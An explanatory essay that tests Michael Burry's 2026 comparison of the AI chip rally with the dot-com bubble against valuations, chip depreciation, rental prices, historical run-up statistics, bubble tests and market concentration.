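The paper doesn't claim that investors were fully rational, only that the prices don't prove they were irrational. Its use of volatility to check the model is weaker evidence than it looks, because prices also swing violently in a speculative mania. Whether or not the prices were rational, buyers lost the same amount when Nasdaq companies' return on book value fell to about −20% in 2001 and share prices fell with it. The argument is easier to apply to Nvidia in 2026, because a forward P/E of 24 takes much less uncertainty to justify than a P/E of 86.

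### Good years and normal years

Burry counters that the ratio uses the wrong earnings. On 5 May he wrote that chip companies were getting "dozens of years of earnings added to their valuations" within days because the next year or two looked secure. He added that they "will cycle, hard."

Chip-making is cyclical because factories take years to build. A shortage raises prices and profits, producers expand, and the new supply arrives all at once, sometimes just as demand weakens.

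Suppose a chip company normally earns $10 a share and trades at $200, a P/E of 20. A shortage then lifts earnings to $30 a share for two years. That adds $40 a share in total, so a buyer who knew the shortage would end should pay at most $240. If the price instead rises to $450, the P/E falls to 15 and the share looks cheaper than before, even though it costs 45 times normal earnings.

Memory chips fitted this pattern best in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Profits from such a price rise seldom last once new factories open. When Samsung and SK Hynix, the big Korean memory makers, announced a huge new chip hub, Burry called it "the beginning of the end".

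Nvidia designs its chips and pays others to make them, so its cycle depends more on its customers. About half of its data center revenue comes from hyperscalers, large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Burry (2026) argued in *The Heretic’s Guide to AI’s Stars Part III* that a temporary phase of training and benchmarking AI models was distorting these customers' demand. He also described a bullwhip effect, in which buyers who fear a shortage order too much and each supplier up the chain magnifies the error.

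According to the Miami Herald's *Michael Burry warns Nvidia's AI demand may be temporary* (2026), Burry calculated that a 20% cut in Microsoft's spending on Nvidia chips would reduce Nvidia's revenue by 4.2%. Nvidia could manage a cut of that size from one customer, but hyperscalers compete with one another and could well cut spending at the same time. The main objection, which the article also gives, is that running AI models for users may take as much computing power as training them, in which case demand would shift from training to running models without shrinking.

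### How the life of a chip affects profit

Depreciation is the yearly charge a company records when it spreads the price of a machine over the years it expects to use it. Burry accuses the hyperscalers of overestimating how long their AI chips will last.

Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips and earns $40 billion a year from them after electricity and other running costs. If it depreciates the chips over three years, depreciation is $33.3 billion a year and profit is $6.7 billion. If it depreciates them over six years, depreciation is $16.7 billion a year and reported profit is $23.3 billion, about three and a half times as high, even though the company paid the same cash for the same chips.

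If the chips last six years, the longer schedule is accurate. But if newer models make them worthless after three, the company will have reported $70 billion of profit over those three years and will still have $50 billion of chips to write off, so its true profit will have been $20 billion.

The effect changes as purchases accumulate. The table shows yearly depreciation, in billions of dollars, for a company that buys $100 billion of chips every year.

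| Year | Three-year life | Six-year life | Difference in reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 67 | 33 | 33 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| 5 | 100 | 83 | 17 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The longer depreciation schedule stops adding to profit by the sixth year if spending stays level and the chips last as long as it assumes. If spending keeps rising, the added profit continues and can grow. The hyperscalers' spending was rising steeply in 2026.

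DSHR's Blog (2025) quotes a summary of the policy changes from *The Economist*. Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its servers from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. Amazon and Oracle went from five years to six in 2024, and Meta from five to five and a half in January 2025. Amazon then returned to five years for some equipment, at a cost of $700 million, or about 1% of its 2025 operating profit. Microsoft's change came before most of the spending on AI chips, so it is doubtful that the original motive was to hide the cost of those chips.

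Estimates of the effect on profits vary. Burry estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, inflating profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*. *The Economist* estimated that a three-year life would cut five companies' combined pre-tax profits by $26 billion a year, or about 8%, and that a two-year life would cut them by twice as much. Webull's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate* (2025) reports that Meta's change alone reduced its depreciation by $2.3 billion in nine months.

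An 8% cut in profit would raise a P/E of 25 to 27. Spending has grown since that estimate, so the cut for 2026 should probably be larger. But even Burry's figure for Oracle would raise the P/E only to about 32, so depreciation alone can't bring the hyperscalers' P/Es to Cisco's level in 2000.

### Nvidia's answer and the rental price of old chips

Nvidia responded in November 2025 with a memo to Wall Street analysts, and Burry said he stood by his analysis, according to Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025). Nvidia argued in the memo, according to The American Bazaar's summary, that customers depreciate AI chips over four to six years because that is how long they use them. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, was still running at high utilization.

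In Deep News' *"Big Short" Investor Burry Responds to NVIDIA Memo* (2025), Burry complains that Nvidia used the memo to answer claims he never made about its own depreciation. His accusation was about Nvidia's customers. One of them, the chip-rental company CoreWeave, defended assuming a six-year life for its chips on the grounds that it can lease them out again years later, according to Valens Research.

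Rental prices for older AI chips have risen, which suggests that the chips are not nearly worthless after three years. SemiAnalysis found that the price of renting Nvidia's H100, its main AI chip of 2023, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers were renewing two- and three-year-old contracts at the original price. SemiAnalysis helps to arrange such rentals and so has an interest in a busy market, but other price lists also show increases. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon raised its price for reserved H100 capacity from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October 2026.

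Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices for chips of different ages. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023, fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips, and rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest. The investor Tunguz found a similar widening of the gap between new and old chips in spring 2026, when the extra cost of renting Nvidia's B200 instead of the previous generation rose from $0.28 an hour to $1.80. Old chips were losing value relative to new ones, as Burry predicted, but the shortage was severe enough to hold up their price.

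So far these prices support the hyperscalers' depreciation schedules for the first two or three years of a chip's life, but they don't show what an old chip would earn in a slump. Richard Jarc, an analyst whom Roytburg cites, argues that demand for the H100 is high largely because a few companies sell AI services below cost with investors' money. When there is too little work, companies switch off their oldest and least efficient chips first, so a chip's working life depends on demand. Burry is therefore probably wrong about depreciation if he is wrong about demand.

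### One company's spending is another's revenue

Depreciation also affects the profits of the whole market, because the seller of a chip records its profit immediately while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. If a hyperscaler buys $100 billion of chips from Nvidia, Nvidia reports about $60 billion of pre-tax profit, based on its operating margin of about 60%. The hyperscaler, depreciating the chips over six years, reports a cost of $16.7 billion in the first year. Together they add about $43 billion to the profits of the S&P 500 that year, even if no customer has yet paid for an AI service.

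In each of the next five years, the hyperscaler reports another $16.7 billion of cost. Over the full six years, the two companies together lose $40 billion unless customers pay enough to cover it. As long as spending rises each year, the seller's new profits exceed the buyer's costs from earlier purchases. If spending stops, those profits disappear while the costs continue. Part of the 29% growth in first-quarter earnings therefore looks temporary, though the cloud companies' own AI revenue was also growing.

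Burry said that the biggest loss-makers had not yet gone public. In 2000, internet companies' losses appeared in the accounts of listed companies. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users of AI chips, were private. Their spending raised the earnings of listed companies, while their losses mostly stayed outside the indexes. Both companies' revenue was growing fast, however. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's at an annual rate of more than $25 billion in spring 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

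Nvidia also invests in some of its customers, including both of those companies, which critics call circular financing. In the November 2025 memo, Nvidia replied that such investments were a small fraction of its revenue. That became harder to maintain in the quarter to April 2026, when it spent $18.6 billion on stakes in private companies, up from $0.6 billion a year earlier. That was 23% of its revenue for the quarter, although not all of the money went to companies that buy its chips.

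### What happened to Cisco's profits

Cisco's results in 2001 show how quickly real profits can disappear. For the quarter to 27 January, Cisco (2001) reported sales up 55% and profit, before exceptional items, up 48% to $1.33 billion. For the quarter to 28 April, it reported sales down 4% and profit down 77% to $230 million (Cisco, 2001). It reported profit of $163 million for the next quarter. Telecommunications and internet companies had run short of money and stopped ordering.

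Those figures exclude the worst part, the $2.77 billion that Cisco set aside in its 2001 financial year for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed. It had been stockpiling parts and promising to buy more. Under normal accounting rules, it lost $2.7 billion in the quarter to April 2001 (Cisco, 2002). Nvidia had $119 billion of supply commitments in May 2026. Its $4.5 billion charge over the China chip a year earlier was a small version of the same event, caused by a government order.

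Strong earnings are weak evidence against Burry's claim that the market resembles the last months of the dot-com bubble. Ten months after the Nasdaq Composite peaked, Cisco's sales were still growing by more than 50%. Excellent results in May 2026, or for several quarters afterwards, would be expected whether or not share prices were near a peak.

But Cisco's shareholders did so badly mainly because the price-earnings multiple fell, not because profits did. Cisco (2002) reported that profit before exceptional items had recovered to $664 million by the quarter to January 2002, half its level of a year earlier. In the quarter to April 2002 the company earned 10 cents a share, compared with 12 cents, on a slightly more generous measure, in the last quarter it reported before the peak. The shares fell about 89% from peak to trough. By the formula at the start of this section, if earnings fell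 by a sixth and the price fell by 89%, the multiple fell by about 87%.

### Current earnings and sustainable earnings

Through November 2026, Nvidia's accounts showed no sign of a slump like Cisco's. The company reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July, up 106% from a year earlier. Revenue in the next quarter was $116 billion, with a gross margin of 74.8%, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*.

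Judging by those results, the May forecasts behind the forward P/E were, if anything, too low. Nvidia's market value of $5.45 trillion was 24 times forecast earnings, so analysts expected about $227 billion of profit over the following year. In the quarter to July, Nvidia earned $54 billion excluding gains on investments, or $216 billion at an annual rate, and revenue then rose another 20%.

Burry's premise that prices had risen faster than earnings was therefore right for Intel, partly right for the rally that began in late March, and only slightly right for Nvidia, whose multiple had risen 9% in a year. For the companies at the centre of the boom, the main gap in 2026 was between current earnings and what they could sustain once their customers stopped raising their spending every year. Nobody could measure that gap in May, and two more quarters of growth did not close it.

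Nvidia's profit would have to come in 79% below the May forecast for its shares to trade at the 2000 level of 117 times earnings. Cisco's quarterly profit fell by more than that in 2001 but regained half its former level within a year. Its shares lost 89% even though earnings largely recovered, because the shares had started at such a high multiple. For Nvidia's shares to fall that far, its profit would have to fall much further and stay down longer.

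## The speed of the rise in chip and technology stocks

Burry's claim that the boom was in its last months rested mainly on how fast prices were rising. Over about two months in spring 2026, chip stocks and the Nasdaq-100 rose nearly as fast as they had before the March 2000 peak, but over two years both had risen less than half as much as they had before that peak. Of the US industries that have risen as far as chip stocks had by May 2026, about half have crashed within two years, and a quarter have peaked within five months.

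The SOX rose more than 10% in the week to 8 May, and Bloomingbit's *After Calling Tesla a Bubble, Michael Burry Warns of a Semiconductor Bubble* puts its gain over the month at about 40%. From late March to 11 May it rose nearly 70%, according to index.vn's *Michael Burry warns AI driven tech rally may be unsustainable*. In those six weeks Intel's share price tripled and Micron's doubled. The index's gain for the year to date was about 65%, so all of it came after late March.

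### The same periods before March 2000

*Dot-Com Bubble Deja Vu?* (Suresh, 2026) reports that Burry compared the two months to 2 June 2026 with the two months to 10 March 2000. The Nasdaq-100 had gained 33.4%, against 37.3% in 2000, and the SOX had gained 92%, against 99%.

Both periods start at or near a low. The 37.3% gain in 2000 matches a start on 6 January, at the bottom of a sell-off in the first week of the year. From 10 January, exactly two months before the Nasdaq Composite peaked, the Nasdaq-100 gained only about 23%. The 2026 period started at the end of a fall during the Iran war. The Nasdaq-100 reached a record 30,660.6 on 2 June, according to Inflation Tool, so the 33.4% gain began at about 22,980. The index had started the year about 10% above that level, so nearly a third of the gain made up losses from earlier in the year.

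Rebounds this steep can also come well before a peak. The Nasdaq Composite hit a low in October 1998, after Russia's debt default. It rose about 40% in the next two months and did not peak for another 15 months.

The table first gives the rise from the most recent low, then the rise over one year and over two years. The one-year and two-year figures are rounded estimates from index levels.

| Period | Nasdaq-100 to 10 March 2000 | Nasdaq-100 to 8 May 2026 | SOX to 10 March 2000 | SOX to 8 May 2026 |
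|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the last low (nine weeks in 2000, six in 2026) | +37% | +27% | +99% | About +65% |
| One year | About +125% | About +45% | More than +200% | About +165% |
| Two years | About +290% | About +60% | More than +300% | About +150% |

Over longer periods, the Nasdaq-100's recent rise does not resemble its dot-com rise. The index almost quadrupled in the two years before March 2000. A 45% gain in a year is large but not rare for it. A Wealth of Common Sense's *The Nasdaq 100* (2025) counts gains of 40% or more in one of every four calendar years since 1995.

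The SOX comes closer, at least over one year. It stood at 4,605 on 2 May 2024, according to YCharts' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector (^SOX)*. It rose more over one year than over two, so all of the two-year gain came in the second year.

### The 784% figure

Many articles reported that the "top 10" stocks had risen 784% in a year, compared with 622% before the dot-com crash. These can't be the ten largest stocks, because Nvidia was the largest and had gained only about 81%. But most readers would take the Miami Herald's phrase "current top 10 AI stocks" to mean the ten largest.

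Jonathan Krinsky, chief market technician at the brokerage BTIG, calculated the figure by averaging the gains of the ten best performers in the Nasdaq-100. Dow Jones' *Top-Performing Nasdaq Stocks Are Partying Like They Did near the Peak* (2026) lists them. Nine make chips, data storage or chip-making equipment: Sandisk, Western Digital, Seagate, Micron, Intel, Lam Research, AMD, Marvell and Applied Materials. The tenth is the media company Warner Bros. Discovery.

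Burry shared these numbers on X, crediting BTIG and Bloomberg, according to JBizNews' *Michael Burry Compares Today’s ‘More Extreme’ Nasdaq Surge To Dot-Com Bubble* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Today's Tech Stock Rally More 'Extreme' Than the Dot-com Bubble* (2026) gives averages of 559% for 1999 (misprinted as 1996), 622% for the year to March 2000 and 784% for the year to 5 May 2026.

Sandisk, which makes flash memory, rose 3,960% and accounted for half of the 2026 average. In 1999 the outlier was Qualcomm, whose one-year gain peaked at 2,620%. Without these two stocks, the 2026 winners were still ahead, as the other nine gained about 431% on average, compared with roughly 330% for the other nine in 1999.

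The 784% gain is an average of only the ten stocks that rose most, so it is a poor guide to how fast technology stocks in general were rising. Two of the ten, Seagate and Western Digital, weren't in the Nasdaq-100 for most of the year and joined in December 2025, after much of their rise. The index as a whole gained about 45%, compared with about 125% in the year to 10 March 2000, which shows how far a few stocks had pulled ahead of the rest in 2026.

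The speed of the rise doesn't measure valuation, as the investor wsissener objects in *The Big Short Is the Wrong Script* (2026). It also doesn't account for how fast the companies were growing. Micron's yearly revenue, for example, was on course to rise from $15.5 billion in 2023 to $107 billion in 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SanDisk Up 558% This Year as Chip Stocks Outpace the 1999 Dot-Com* (2026).

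Krinsky was less alarmed than Burry. He thought chip stocks might fall 25% to 30%, but expected nothing like the 84% that the SOX lost between 2000 and 2002, because company results were much better. On 6 May he wrote that the day had "all the makings of a swing high", meaning a short-term peak. The SOX kept rising and ended May at 12,829, according to Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor*, about 10% above its level on 8 May.

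### How an overlay chart produces a match

On 6 May, Burry published a chart that overlaid the SOX from 1996 to 2000 on the SOX since 2022. He wrote that the match was "closer than numbers alone would suggest", according to *Michael Burry Adds To NVDA, QQQ Puts, Warns AI Trade Resembles Dot-Com* (Jain, 2026).

To make such a chart, an analyst chooses an index, picks a stretch of each period, lines the two up at some date and rescales the prices so that both lines fill the same space. Giving each line its own vertical axis often amounts to this calculation:

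height on the chart = (price − lowest price) ÷ (highest price − lowest price)

Both lines then run between 0 and 1, however much each index rose. A 60% gain in the Nasdaq-100 over two years ends at the same height as a 290% gain. If both lines instead start at 100, they end at 160 and 390 and no longer look alike.

An ordinary vertical scale can also make steady growth look like a bubble. An index that grows 40% a year rises from 100 to 140, 196, 274 and then 384 in four years. It gains 40 points in the first year and 110 in the fourth, so the line bends upwards even though the growth rate is constant. On a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage gains have equal height, the same index is a straight line.

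The choice of dates matters most for Burry's claim about timing. The 1990s line ends at a peak, so an analyst who places the latest price beside that peak assumes that today's market is at a peak too. Burry changed the date he matched to the 2000 peak more than once. *Behold the Bull-Trap* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that in June he matched March 2000 to 2 June, and in November he matched it to the October 2026 high. In the week of Burry's May post, Paul Tudor Jones looked at the same history and placed the market about a year before its peak, according to the Miami Herald.

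The Nasdaq Composite peaked on 10 March 2000, but the Nasdaq-100 peaked on 27 March, according to Crossing Wall Street's *The Nasdaq 100 Seven Years On* (2007). Burry used the Composite's date, 10 March, for the Nasdaq-100.

The rise in technology stocks matched the dot-com bubble just as closely in March 2018, but no comparable crash followed. Bloomberg's *Looking Like Bubble, FANG Rally Outpacing Heyday of Tech Frenzy* (2018) reported that an index of ten large technology stocks had risen 67% a year since early 2016, compared with 66% a year for the Nasdaq Composite in the last two years of the dot-com bubble. A strategist quoted in the article wondered whether this was "a mini-1999 all over again".

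No collapse like the dot-com crash followed. The Nasdaq-100's next losing calendar year was 2022, when it returned −32.4%, and even after that fall it was more than 50% above its March 2018 level.

Krinsky had found a parallel with 1999 in July 2025. The Nasdaq-100 had closed above its average price of the previous 20 days for 60 sessions in a row, according to Dow Jones' *Party Like It's 1999* (2025). The similar streak in 1999 came more than a year before the peak.

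### How often steep rises end in a crash

To estimate the odds of a crash, an investor needs to look at every industry whose stocks rose as fast, not just one famous bubble. That includes industries that have been forgotten because they didn't crash. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) assembled such a list in *Bubbles for Fama*. The title refers to Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate in economics who argues that nobody has found a reliable way to identify bubbles in advance.

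"Bubbles for Fama" divides US companies into 48 industries and measures their monthly returns from 1926 to 2014. It lists an industry if it had returned at least 100% over two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. The industry also needed a return of at least 50% over five years, which kept out industries that were only recovering from a slump. The paper counts a crash if the industry fell 40% or more from any point in the next two years.

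This gave 40 run-ups, of which 21 crashed. The authors repeated the exercise with other thresholds and with industries in other countries.

| Two-year rise of at least | US run-ups | Crashed, US | Crashed, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 50% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 67% |

The average US industry had a 14% chance of a crash over any two-year period, and a very steep rise made a crash several times more likely.

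But investors who bought the 40 industries after a 100% run-up did not lose money on average. The industries returned 7% over the next year and 0% over two years. The 21 that crashed returned −42% over two years, while the other 19 returned 46%. Computer software, for example, rose steeply up to August 1978 and then gained another 128% in two years.

Even the industries that crashed usually rose further first. On average, they peaked six months after entering the list, at prices 30% higher. Computer hardware entered in March 1999 and rose a further 113% over 17 months. Electronic equipment, the category that includes chips, entered in December 1999 and rose only 31% over three months before peaking.

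The SOX had narrowly met the same test by 8 May 2026. It had risen about 150% in two years, while the S&P 500 had risen about 43%, a gap of slightly more than 100 percentage points. Based on the US record, that implies roughly even odds of a 40% fall within two years. The Nasdaq-100 was far below the threshold, having beaten the S&P 500 by less than 20 percentage points.

The SOX is only a rough substitute for the industry that Greenwood and colleagues measured. It caps the weight of its largest companies, while they weighted each company by its full market value. Nvidia would count for more under their method, and its enormous gains in 2023 and 2024 might have put chip stocks on the list well before 2026.

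Burry's comparison to "the last months" of 1999–2000 implied that chip stocks were within about five months of a peak, which is also a narrower claim than a crash within two years. Of the 40 US run-ups, ten crashed from a peak that came within five months of entering the list. By that count, the chance that chip stocks were so close to a peak was about one in four, which is high enough to justify caution but makes Burry's timing less likely than not.

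Greenwood and colleagues also looked for features that separated the crashes from the other run-ups. The run-ups that crashed tended to have:

- a larger increase in volatility
- more companies issuing new shares
- a larger rise in the P/E of the whole market
- bigger gains among younger companies than older ones
- a more abrupt rise, with more of it near the end

Chip stocks in 2026 matched the last of these very well. The SOX had made its whole two-year gain in the second year, and the chip fund SOXX stood about 60% above its average price over the previous 200 trading days. Chip stocks matched less closely on age, since Intel, Micron, AMD and Western Digital are all decades old.

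Sales growth did not help predict which US run-ups would crash, although it helped somewhat in other countries. This weakens a common reply to Burry that the chip rally was safe because chip companies' sales were growing so fast.

The paper acknowledges that 40 cases are few and that they are not independent. Eight of the 21 crashes came from two booms, in the late 1920s and the late 1990s, so odds calculated from this list are based partly on the dot-com bubble itself.

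### Statistical tests for explosive prices

Economists also have a formal test for the kind of rise that Burry described, in which prices go up because they have been going up. Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu published the best-known version in 2011. In simplified form, it estimates this equation:

change in price this month = α + β × last month's price + random noise

In an ordinary market β is about zero, because the level of the price has no effect on how much it changes next. If β is above zero, a higher price leads to a bigger rise, which leads to a higher price still. Economists call this explosive growth. They normally use the logarithm of the price, so steady growth of 40% a year doesn't count as explosive, because the percentage growth has to speed up.

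A single estimate over many years can miss a bubble, so the test repeats the estimate as each month of data is added. An explosive period starts when the evidence for a positive β rises above a set threshold and ends when it falls back below it. A later version by Phillips, Shuping Shi and Yu also varies the starting month, which helps when the data contain more than one bubble.

Phillips, Wu and Yu found explosive growth in the Nasdaq Composite of the 1990s but not in its companies' dividends. They dated the start of this growth to mid-1995, almost five years before the peak, when the Composite was at or below about 1,000. An investor who sold at that signal would have received less than the shares were worth at the bottom of the crash in October 2002.

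Studies disagree on whether the AI boom has included a period of explosive growth in the Nasdaq Composite. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) applied the later version of the test to the index from 1975 to 2025 and found the last phase of the dot-com bubble, but no explosive period between 2020 and 2025. A 2025 study by Basele and colleagues, which the paper cites, found explosive growth in both the Composite and the seven largest technology stocks.

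*Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) used a different variant, which allows for one bubble in each series. It also found no bubble in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026. But it found a bubble in the chip manufacturer TSMC starting in September 2025 and one in Micron starting in October 2025, and both were continuing when the data ended. The two papers appeared in April 2026, too early to cover the rally that prompted Burry's posts. Their results are consistent with the run-ups, which were extreme for some chip stocks and ordinary for the wider index.

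A positive result doesn't prove that prices are too high. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out that explosive prices can reflect explosive growth in the business itself. Phillips, Wu and Yu could dismiss that explanation for the 1990s because dividends had not grown explosively. It is harder to dismiss for Micron, whose revenue was on course to grow sevenfold in three years, though much of that growth came from the memory shortage.

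## Market concentration and breadth

On 8 May 2026 the S&P 500 closed at a record, yet 1.4 of its stocks fell for every one that rose, according to the Miami Herald. The index weights companies by size, so a few very large ones can lift it while most of the others decline. People who call such a market concentrated or narrow may mean any of the following:

- A few companies hold much of the index's value. The usual measure is the top-ten share, which is the combined market value of the ten largest companies divided by the value of the whole index.
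- One industry holds much of the value. The measure is the sector weight, which analysts calculate the same way for all the companies in an industry.
- Few stocks are rising. Analysts call this poor breadth. They measure it by the share of stocks that rose on a given day, or that stand above their own average price of the past 50 or 200 trading days.

In May 2026 the ten largest companies and the technology sector each made up a larger share of the S&P 500's value than in March 2000. Breadth was poor, but probably better than at the dot-com peak.

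### The ten largest companies

The top-ten share was 40.8% on 18 May 2026, compared with 26.6% at the peak of the dot-com bubble, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management data in Pandit and Hill's *Record Market Highs Are Masking Growing Concentration Risks in Portfolios*.

In late March 2000 the ten largest US companies were Microsoft, Cisco, General Electric, Intel, Exxon Mobil, Walmart, Oracle, IBM, Citigroup and the telephone equipment maker Lucent. In May 2026 the largest were Nvidia, Alphabet and Apple, followed by Microsoft, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta and Tesla. Berkshire Hathaway and Walmart probably held the last two places.

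Six of the ten largest companies in 2000 were technology companies, but the other four were an industrial group, an oil company, a retailer and a bank. In 2026, seven of the ten largest either sold AI chips or bought them on a huge scale, so bad news about AI could hurt most of the ten at once.

Most of the 2000 giants had lost their places by 2026. Only Microsoft, and probably Walmart, were among the ten largest in both years.

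### Share of value and share of earnings

A large share of an index's value is less worrying if the same companies earn a large share of its profits:

share of value ÷ share of earnings = the group's P/E ÷ the index's P/E

Suppose an index is worth $1,000 and its companies earn $50, which gives it a P/E of 20. Ten of the companies are together worth $400, or 40% of the index. If those ten earn $20, their P/E is also 20, and investors pay the same for a dollar of their profit as for a dollar of the other companies' profit. If the ten earn only $10, their P/E is 40, but their share of the index is still 40%.

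The S&P 500's ten largest companies earned 34% of the index's profits in May 2026, according to *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They made up 40.8% of its market value, or 1.2 times their share of profits, so investors paid about 20% more for a dollar of the top ten's profit than for a dollar of the whole index's.

The top ten stocks' valuation premium over the index was larger in 2000. CFA Institute's *Market Concentration and Lost Decades* (2025) put the top ten at 37% of value and 28% of earnings in early 2025, which implies a price-earnings ratio about 32% above the index's. It found gaps of nearly that size between the two shares only in 2000 and in August 2020. If the gap in 2000 was also about nine points, the top ten had roughly 27% of value and 18% of earnings, and their price-earnings ratio was about 50% above the index's.

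Fortune's list of company profits for 1999 shows that market value and profit were only loosely connected. The phone company SBC and Bank of America each earned more than Microsoft, but neither was among the ten most valuable companies. Cisco was not among the 20 most profitable, but Computerworld's *Network World 200 Market Cap Passes $5 Trillion* (2000) reported that it became the most valuable company in the world in March 2000, when its market value passed $555 billion. In May 2026, the most valuable company, Nvidia, was also one of the most profitable.

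Since early 2025, the top ten companies' share of earnings had partly caught up with their share of market value, which CFA Institute had said would take "a herculean effort". The gap can also close for a bad reason, as it did after 2000, when the top ten's share of earnings rose to match their share of value while overall company earnings collapsed. In spring 2026 total earnings were growing fast, though the comparison still rests on the assumption that boom-time profits are normal.

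### Technology's share, then and now

Technology made up 39.4% of the S&P 500's value on 1 June 2026, compared with nearly 35% in March 2000, according to Reuters' *US tech stocks' market dominance reaches new heights and presents new risks* (2026). The research firm Bespoke calculated that the sector earned more than a quarter of the index's profits, almost twice its share in early 2000. Dividing the sector's share of value by its share of profits implies that investors paid about 1.5 times as much for a dollar of technology profit as for a dollar of the index's profit in 2026, compared with about 2.5 times as much in 2000.

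These sector weights cover different kinds of company. In 2018 S&P Dow Jones Indices and MSCI, which define the sectors, moved Alphabet and Meta from technology to a new communication services sector. In 2023 they moved Visa and Mastercard to financials. Amazon counts as a retailer. Reuters found that technology and AI-investing companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, made up more than half of the S&P 500. The technology sector's weight in 2026 would probably have been close to half under the definitions of 2000, which included internet companies such as Yahoo.

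The 2000 figure also leaves out part of the boom, because telephone companies had their own sector. A theme is therefore harder to measure than a sector. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) lists 41 AI-related companies, including eight utilities, that account for 48.7% of the index in October 2026. By Bianco's comparison, only the nineteenth-century railway boom took up more of the market. Bianco concedes that no such list is perfect, and a looser definition of "AI-related" would produce a higher figure.

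### Breadth in May 2026 and in 1999

Chip stocks accounted for most of the S&P 500's gain on 8 May. Micron and Sandisk rose more than 15% each, and technology was the only sector to gain more than 0.5%, according to Briefing.com's *Semiconductor rebound fuels fresh record highs* (2026). The S&P 500 rose 0.8%, but its equal-weighted version, in which the smallest company counts as much as Nvidia, rose only 0.3%. The Miami Herald reported that 28 stocks in the index reached a 52-week high that day and 30 reached a 52-week low.

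The pattern continued the next week. On 13 May, the S&P 500 gained 0.7% even though only about 180 of its stocks rose (DePorre, 2026, *Stock Strength Becomes Historically Narrow Amid AI Rampage*). Phillips reported that fewer than 55% of the index's stocks were above their 50-day average.

Goldman Sachs measures breadth by comparing how far the S&P 500 and its median stock are below their 52-week highs. At the end of April, the index was at its high and the median stock was 13% below its own. Except for an episode in 2023, that was the narrowest reading since the dot-com bubble (Cingari, 2026). Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman, nevertheless told clients that the market was "far less narrow" than in 1999–2000, Lichtenberg reports.

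| S&P 500 | Dot-com peak | Spring 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies, share of value | 26.6% | 40.8% (18 May) | Pandit and Hill |
| Ten largest companies, share of earnings | Roughly 18% (estimate) | 34% | CFA Institute; Lichtenberg |
| Technology sector, share of value | Nearly 35% | 39.4% (1 June) | Reuters |
| Technology sector, share of earnings | About 14% | More than 25% | Reuters |
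| Goldman's breadth gap | More than 13 points | 13 points (30 April) | Cingari |

The market narrowed unusually fast in 2026. Reuters reported that in the nine weeks to 29 May the S&P 500 beat its equal-weighted version by more than in any other nine-week period since 1990, including those in the dot-com bubble. But the 2026 rally started from a broader market. Morningstar's *Has the US stock market gotten any less concentrated?* shows that technology stocks fell more than 8% in the first quarter while energy stocks gained 38%.

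Market breadth was poor for the last two years of the dot-com bubble, much longer than it has been in the AI market. The running total of rising minus falling stocks on the New York Stock Exchange peaked in April 1998, almost two years before the Nasdaq Composite did. In 1999 the S&P 500 returned 21% and its equal-weighted version about 12%.

Breadth has been narrow throughout the bull market that began in October 2022. In early June 2026, about 60% of S&P 500 stocks were above their 200-day moving average. That is well below the 73% typical when the index sets records, but Adam Turnquist of the brokerage LPL told Reuters that the share had averaged only 61% since October 2022.

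### The stocks that investors abandoned

Burry's version of this premise was that the rest of the market was being thrown away. In 1999, he wrote on 18 May, "The old economy and international stuff just got ditched," as quoted in Market Briefs' *Michael Burry Loads Up On MercadoLibre, Adobe, And Lululemon* (2026). He had been buying the companies in that headline, along with PayPal and the animal-health company Zoetis. He called them part of a "mass whale fall happening away from the main spectacle", according to the Miami Herald's *Michael Burry buys beaten-down, forgotten fintech stock*. (A whale fall is a carcass that sinks to the seabed, where it feeds other animals for years.)

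In the last weeks of the dot-com bubble, old-economy stocks were falling steeply. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large, mostly older companies, lost 16% between 14 January and 7 March 2000, while the Nasdaq Composite rose by about a fifth. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's insurance and manufacturing group, hit a low of about half its 1998 high on 10 March, the day the Composite peaked.

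Nothing that severe was happening in May 2026. On 8 May the Dow was up 3.2% for the year and an index of medium-sized companies, the S&P MidCap 400, was up 11.9%, more than the S&P 500's 8.1%, by Briefing.com's figures. The Russell 2000 index of small companies had gained 15.3%. (That is weaker evidence of a healthy market than it seems, since the Russell 2000 also kept pace with the S&P 500 in 1999.)

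The sharpest split in 2026 was within the technology sector, where software stocks, among the favourites in 1999, lagged behind chipmakers. Reuters reported that Micron, Intel and AMD all more than doubled between late March and early June, while software stocks rose 28%, recovering only part of their losses from earlier in the year. Adobe was still about 65% below its 2021 high in late May, according to Burry (2026), in *[Abridged] Software & Payments Stocks Part II*.

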